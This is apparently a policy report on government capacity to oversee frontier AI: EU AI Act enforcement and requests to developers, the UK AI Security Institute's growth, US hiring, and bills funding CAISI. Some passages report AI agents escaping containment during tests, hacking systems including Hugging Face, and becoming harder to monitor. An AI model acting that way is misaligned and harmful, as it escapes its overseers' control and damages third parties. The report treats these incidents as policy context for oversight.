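In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber on its own initiative. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late May, Anthropic proposed letting the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the model. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

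The US government was part of the problem. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, and that the administration generally opposed sharing it with foreign governments. The June export controls further complicated the talks. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

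This is weak evidence that the Act's powers secure access. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" for the access, and nothing public suggests that it invoked Article 92. ENISA was doing the testing, but the AI Office has to decide whether a developer has broken the Act.

The June controls also exposed a limit that more staff would not remove. If American law forbids a company to share a model and European law requires it, the company would probably obey American law, because violating it carries criminal penalties, while violating European law carries a fine.

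### Why the high-risk duties slipped

Under the AI Act's original timetable, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to show by August 2026 that the software was accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act does not specify how accurate the software must be. Technical standards were supposed to supply such details, and in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Their committees need broad agreement among national delegations and rely heavily on volunteers, many of whom work for companies the standards will affect.

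In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have postponed the high-risk duties until the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready, but no later than a final deadline. The version legislators passed instead uses the fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

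The EU also faced political pressure to relax the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology laws. *Governing rapid technological change*, the survey of European experts, describes the Omnibus as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition and a new emphasis on competitiveness.

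The duties the EU postponed were mostly those that depended on missing standards, as one would expect if the missing standards were the main cause of the delay. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, even though they apply mainly to American companies and annoy Washington the most. American pressure therefore explains little of the delay.

The missing standards did not make a delay legally necessary. A company can comply without a standard, although it is presumed to comply if it follows one. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. Some concessions in the Omnibus are unrelated to the missing standards. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* lists, for example, the extension of some exemptions to somewhat larger companies. Most likely, the missing standards made the original date unattractive, and political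 pressure made postponing it easier than the alternatives. The shortage of experts may also have contributed, because writing common specifications for hiring software, credit scoring and border control would have taken a lot of technical staff.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers who received the first requests, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then, so the earlier date is probably right.

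One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. These companies were asked for the summaries and an account of how they comply with copyright law.

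Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Christoph writes that companies face fines if they fail to respond. The title leaves some doubt about which rule applies, and a company could use that doubt to delay its response.

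The summer's hacking incidents were a harder test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them before they became public, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI gave little advance notice, because it went public within days of tracing the attack to its own agents. Still, the Commission learned of the incidents before it could fine anyone. The duty to report serious incidents had by then applied for almost a year, and the companies knew that enforcement was days away.

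In October the office sent both companies formal requests about the incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. That judgment implies that someone at the office had read the documents closely. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

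It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this reading, the office could act only after a test had gone wrong, when supervision is least useful. Another argument, which people familiar with the matter made to Bloomberg, is that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

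Those people also said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission opened proceedings against the social media company X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and first fined it two years later. At that pace, a fine for the summer's hacks would come around the end of 2028.

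### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* used a Policy Delphi, a method that asks a panel of experts several rounds of questions to map where they disagree. The paper came out in December 2025, but the researchers ran the survey in the spring and summer of 2024, when the AI Office was months old. They invited 203 people and 29 took part, with 22 answering the first round and 19 the second. Nearly all the answers came from academics, think tank staff and EU policymakers. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

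In the first round, 81 per cent of respondents, or about 18 people, expected AI to outpace governments. The panel reached no consensus on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcement agency, though most hoped it would.

The second round asked what would keep European rules effective as the technology changed. Experts rated each factor from 1 to 5:

| Factor | Total score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 80 |
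| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 71 |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on one technology | 65 |
| Regulating according to risk | 65 |
| Writing standards with industry | 64 |
| Supervised test environments for companies | 61 |

Twelve of the 18 respondents gave resources the top mark of five. The panel thought money and staff mattered more than flexible definitions and test environments, although the EU has put great effort into both of those. Four-fifths also opposed continuing to rely on industry's own standards and codes of practice. The record since then is mixed, because the standards were late but the code mostly worked.

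The survey deserves modest weight. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more than most about regulation. Some of the invited policymakers worked in the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and officials tend to favour more funding for their own department. The researchers also did not show the panel the full results of the first round, so we don't know whether people would have changed their minds after seeing what others thought. Still, the survey is useful evidence that well-informed Europeans foresaw the enforcement problem two years before the enforcement powers began.

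### Whether authority brought expertise

On a more favourable reading, the Act created a supervisor and a flow of information that the EU would otherwise lack. This reading has some merit, since more than 30 companies that had ignored informal talks now have to account for their training data, and people who work with developers have a confidential channel for reporting violations. If the EU had waited for a fully staffed office, the law might never have passed, because governments rarely hire experts to enforce rules that do not exist.

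However, Britain built a stronger testing institute without passing a law. Legal authority seems to have given the EU a reason to hire people but not the means to pay them well. The Act helped the office most in obtaining documents, but these are less useful to an office that cannot check them. In November campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, Uuk reports.

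The high-risk duties are good evidence that the EU promised more than it could deliver, but the general-purpose rules are evidence against this view. Both parts of the Act left technical details for later. A small group of invited experts could write a code for a few dozen developers in ten months, while standards committees had to satisfy many industries at once. A government with few experts can therefore legislate early with less risk if the law covers few companies and a specific person or group is responsible for writing the details quickly. The year between the start of the general-purpose duties and the start of enforcement also helped, because it gave the office time to hire.

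The delay of the high-risk duties weakens companies' incentive to prepare for the next deadline. A company that spent 2025 preparing its hiring software for August 2026 paid for lawyers and testing, while a competitor that correctly guessed the date would move put off that spending. Both now have until December 2027, and the company that prepared on time has less reason to believe the new date will hold.

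## How fast governments can build expertise, and whether they use it

The European Union made its AI Office responsible for enforcing a law, then struggled to hire people to do it. Britain started by hiring people and had a working testing institute within a year.

### Britain's first year

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined as chair in June. The department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, a PhD student who had paused his studies to join. The taskforce's first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), covers the next 11 weeks, and later reports cover what followed.

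| Date | What Britain had |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience |
| September 2023 | Researchers with more than 50 years' experience between them, and promises of model access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI |
| October 2023 | A research team three times as large, with 150 years' experience, and 11 partner organisations |
| March 2024 | A completed test of a frontier model before its release |
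| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers and the first published results |
| November 2024 | 16 models evaluated |

The October figures come from Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, those for the following spring from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the number of models from Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. These are all the institute's own claims, and adding up years of experience makes any growing team look impressive. The dates of the tests are more informative. Britain went from one researcher to testing an unreleased model in about nine months. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in that time.

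Political backing explains much of the speed. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting an international AI summit that November and wanted results to present there. Hogarth reported to him as well as to the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director came from the prime minister's private office. The taskforce also borrowed people from other organisations. Its research director kept his professorship at Oxford, and ARC Evals (later METR) helped with the tests.

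Computing power took longer to obtain. The data science team at 10 Downing Street supplied some at the start, and the government committed £1.5 billion to computing capacity for public bodies and universities. But Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol that the taskforce helped to set up, did not fully open until July 2025.

Persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That figure combines an ordinary civil service salary with a large allowance for technical skill. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies.

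Britain's pay ceiling is lower than the American one. US federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, although most ordinary federal jobs stop just under $200,000. So Britain did not get ahead by paying more than Washington could. It did benefit from Google DeepMind being based in London, because some researchers could join the government without moving. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, according to its homepage.

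### Hiring and losing technologists in Washington

President Biden's AI hiring drive began in October 2023. The White House reported more than 200 hires by July 2024 and more than 250 by October, or about 20 a month. The British institute added only about three technical researchers a month in its first year, but it put them all in one office with a single mission. The American recruits went to agencies across the government, mostly to help those agencies use AI.

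In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 40 people from the US Digital Service, and 21 more resigned in protest. On 1 March it closed 18F, which employed about 90. The two teams lost about 150 technologists within a few weeks. Most were not AI specialists, but hiring that many people at the pace of Biden's hiring drive would take about seven months.

The administration then started hiring again. In December 2025 the government's personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The June 2026 executive order directed the office to expand the Tech Force's cybersecurity hiring, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*.

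The Tech Force's target is four times the number of people Biden's drive had hired by October 2024, but it is only a target. Early-career engineers can modernise a benefits system, and some will learn to test models, but few could design a test of whether a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. The dismissals of 2025 probably also made the next round of hiring harder, because researchers considering leaving a secure job for the government now know how easily it can fire people on probation.

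### Pay, tours of duty and secondments

Governments can attract experts by paying them more than other officials. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" above the usual salary limits. This would help recruit people who want to join but can't afford to on the usual salary. It would not match the highest competing offers, because even a salary of $400,000 is far below an offer in the millions.

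Michael Kratsios prefers tours of duty, in which people accept lower pay for a limited time. But an office of 24 people on two-year tours has to recruit one person every month to stay the same size, and those who leave take what they have learned with them. Someone who expects to return to OpenAI within a year may also hesitate to write a harsh report about it. Britain applies its ordinary civil service rules on later employment, which can delay or restrict the jobs former officials take.

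Secondments, in which an expert works for the government while keeping a job elsewhere, suit academics well but suit developers' employees badly, because many of those employees own shares in their employer. Few people would knowingly make the sacrifice Hogarth made. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion.

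In the United States, it is a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The government could let a seconded engineer keep shares in Anthropic on the condition that they don't work on Anthropic's models. However, a ruling against OpenAI might also raise the value of those shares, so the engineer might have to avoid working on rivals' models too. Because there are so few frontier developers, that would leave the engineer little useful work.

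### Calling up experts in an emergency

Permanent hiring is too slow for a crisis. Federal hiring takes 100 days on average, so if an agency had begun recruiting an expert on 13 July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, that person would have started work around 21 October.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, including co-authors from the Institute for Law & AI, treats bringing in experts for a crisis as a separate problem from filling permanent posts. It finds that the US government has too few AI security specialists to handle a national security crisis, and cannot hire outside experts and give them security clearances quickly enough. The government has to do most of the hiring and clearance work beforehand, so that an expert with a clearance and a signed contract can start the next day.

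The administration has accepted part of the argument. A 2026 presidential memorandum orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The non-profit Horizon is also starting a fellowship to move experienced people into federal offices quickly, according to its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* In Congress, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help members assess incidents by drawing on their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

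A reserve works best when the experts don't work for the company in trouble. In July the people who knew most about OpenAI's agents worked at OpenAI, and its rivals' employees would have had a commercial interest in the findings. The reserve should therefore include plenty of academics and former employees, even though they may know less about the latest systems. It also needs permanent officials who know whom to call and what to ask. The reserve would be less useful if the government treated it as a reason to employ fewer of those officials.

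### Letting AI do some of the work

A government with too few experts could use AI to make them more productive. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and will eventually be unable to oversee companies that work much faster than it does. A government that waits too long may also rush to adopt AI after a crisis, with little time to check what it is buying.

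Britain offers some encouraging evidence. Officials used frontier models in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which the government then fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. But confirming that a model has correctly judged a developer's safety report is much harder than confirming a software flaw, which an engineer can usually do by reproducing it.

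Forethought also warns against hurrying. Somebody could exploit AI systems to undermine the government's independence, and agencies could deploy unsafe systems. An official who uses Claude to assess Anthropic's safety report depends on Anthropic for both the report and the means of checking it. A rival's model would be better, but the official would still need to know when that model was wrong.

Forethought's proposals include hiring more technical staff, making procurement easier, testing AI more before agencies use it in high-stakes work, and forming emergency teams of outside experts. Forethought also proposes preparing private or foreign substitutes for important government functions in case the federal government becomes largely ineffective. Preparing for a collapse this way is prudent, but it could make the government more dependent on the companies it is supposed to oversee.

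Some lawyers propose making the timing of regulation depend on these tools, through an "automatability trigger" (Institute for Law & AI, *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, 2026). Congress would pass a rule now, such as a ban on exporting certain dangerous models, but it would take effect only once an AI system could identify the models the rule covers for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent each.

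This would spare companies an expensive rule that came too early. But even with a 1 per cent error rate, half of the system's warnings could be false. If 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 more. Officials would also have to confirm the error rates. To be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, they would need to test it on about 300 known dangerous models without a miss, and there may not be that many. The trigger therefore reduces the number of experts a government needs for routine enforcement, but not the skill it needs to switch the rule on. The proposal also acknowledges that the commerce secretary, who would make the decision in its example, could delay it.

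Officials who run powerful models can lose control of them too. The Institute for Law & AI lists UK AISI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. If Congress gives CAISI a much larger budget, part of it should be spent on secure testing facilities.

### What Congress would pay for

H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, would write CAISI into law and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was unanimous. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this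 amount "insufficient".

| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing appropriation | $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee, not yet law |
| Obernolte's amendment to it | $100 million a year | Withdrawn in June |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $300 million in total, 2027–2029 | Not yet law |

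Congress authorises spending in one law and normally provides the money in another. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but the appropriations committees could still give it $10 million. Transformer reports that the $20 million figure comes from a ceiling those committees impose on new bills. Obernolte explained the figure by saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Both explanations may be true. The committee's chairman said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

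The British institute has a little over 100 technical staff and a budget of $80–90 million, or up to $900,000 per technical employee, including computing power, support staff and all other costs. At that rate, $20 million might pay for about 22 to 25 technical staff, and $100 million for more than 110, which would give the United States a slightly bigger institute than Britain's.

Two less noticed amendments may matter almost as much. Obernolte wanted to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, and Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed authorising the repayment of loans. The House Science Committee lists both as withdrawn. CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund equals a year of its normal budget, so repaying it without extra money would be hard. The committee did accept an amendment telling CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves,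 which gives the centre more work.

Obernolte is still seeking the larger sum. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reported that House Republicans hoped to get a bill from the summer passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The article gives a figure of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, which matches the draft Great American AI Act. Any bill that does not become law before 3 January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

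Democrats will then hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They could probably pass more money for CAISI, but Obernolte's larger package would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats oppose. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by voting on the CAISI money separately.

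### Whether knowledge is the real shortage

Some people doubt that more experts would change much, because they think governments already know enough to act but lack either the will or the legal authority. If they are right, we would expect governments to make decisions without using expert findings, even where good experts have produced them.

CAISI fits this prediction fairly well. Its staff are well regarded, but Transformer calls the centre only "peripherally involved" in the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Politico named seven officials who took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included the treasury and commerce secretaries and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI.

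However, those seven officials may have needed technical knowledge to see that they should ask CAISI. The Associated Press points out that President Trump's first two AI advisers of this term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists whose expertise was in investing, not evaluating models. A minister who has never seen a model tested may not realise that jailbreaks range from trivial to serious, and so may treat the first alarming phone call as sufficient evidence. The seven officials did rely on CAISI afterwards to judge whether Anthropic's new safeguards worked. Experts seem to matter most when decision-makers know they have a specific technical question.

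UK AISI, which works with the National Cyber Security Centre, has no legal power over developers, but they act on the vulnerabilities it finds. This is evidence that expertise can be useful without authority. Developers have their own reasons to fix a flaw that makes their product dangerous, so they mainly need somebody to find it.

The institute has had less success when a developer or a foreign government stood to lose something. It regained access to American models in October 2026 only after the British government worked with the developers and the American government. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, but the expected AI bill had still not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Britain's AI minister promised new safeguards in October, but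 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

British ministers have had good technical advice for three years and have passed no law on frontier AI. One explanation is that they lack the will. Another is that the advice did not favour a law, since evaluations can measure what a model does without settling whether legislation would help. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because the AI Security Institute says that for its first two years it mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

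### Making expertise count

H.R. 9363 would put CAISI in statute, which would protect it from an administration that wanted to close it and might attract staff who want a stable job. The bill would not require anyone to follow the centre's advice, and the president would still decide who ran it. The drawback for democracy is small, because elected legislators would set the centre's tasks, though a later administration would have to keep an office it disliked until it could persuade Congress to change the law.

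The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome findings that delay a product. Energy already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move to War would give the centre better access to secrets but would probably make its results harder to publish.

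Making the centre independent would reduce political pressure on its findings, but it might also reduce its influence. UK AISI is part of a government department, under ordinary Treasury controls and ministers who answer to Parliament, and much of its influence seems to come from being close to the prime minister. Independence would also make mistakes harder to correct. If most of an independent centre's staff thought AI risks were exaggerated, or most thought they were enormous, voters could do little about it.

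A duty to publish weakens accountability less, since it helps voters judge their government. UK AISI never certifies a model as safe, and it cannot release all its results because some contain sensitive material. But a testing centre could publish its main conclusion and say whether officials had followed it. Developers might volunteer less access if they expected bad publicity, which is a reason to combine publication with a legal right of access.

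The most direct way to get governments to use expertise is to give experts a required role in decisions, as Britain has done for large budget changes. The Office for Budget Responsibility, established in law in 2011, publishes independent forecasts of the public finances but cannot veto a tax cut. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Government borrowing costs jumped, and within weeks most of the cuts were abandoned. In 2024 Parliament required an independent assessment before any government announces tax or spending changes that large, with an exception for temporary emergency measures.

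A similar law for AI would require CAISI to publish an assessment before the commerce secretary restricted a model, or within a few days afterwards in an emergency. The secretary could overrule CAISI but would have to give reasons, so the decision would stay with someone an elected president can dismiss. The law would probably be weaker than the British version, because investors who lend to a government react quickly to a bad budget, and nobody reacts that way when a minister ignores an AI evaluation.

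The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, goes much further. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the review.

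Staff size is therefore decisive. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, some of them after release. An NSA team with a similar workload might keep up with the main releases, but reviewing every substantial modification would take more people. The bill would also give a secretive intelligence agency something close to a veto over commercial products. If the NSA blocked a harmless model or approved a dangerous one, voters might never learn why. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the commerce secretary to sign each decision and publish the NSA's unclassified conclusions with it.
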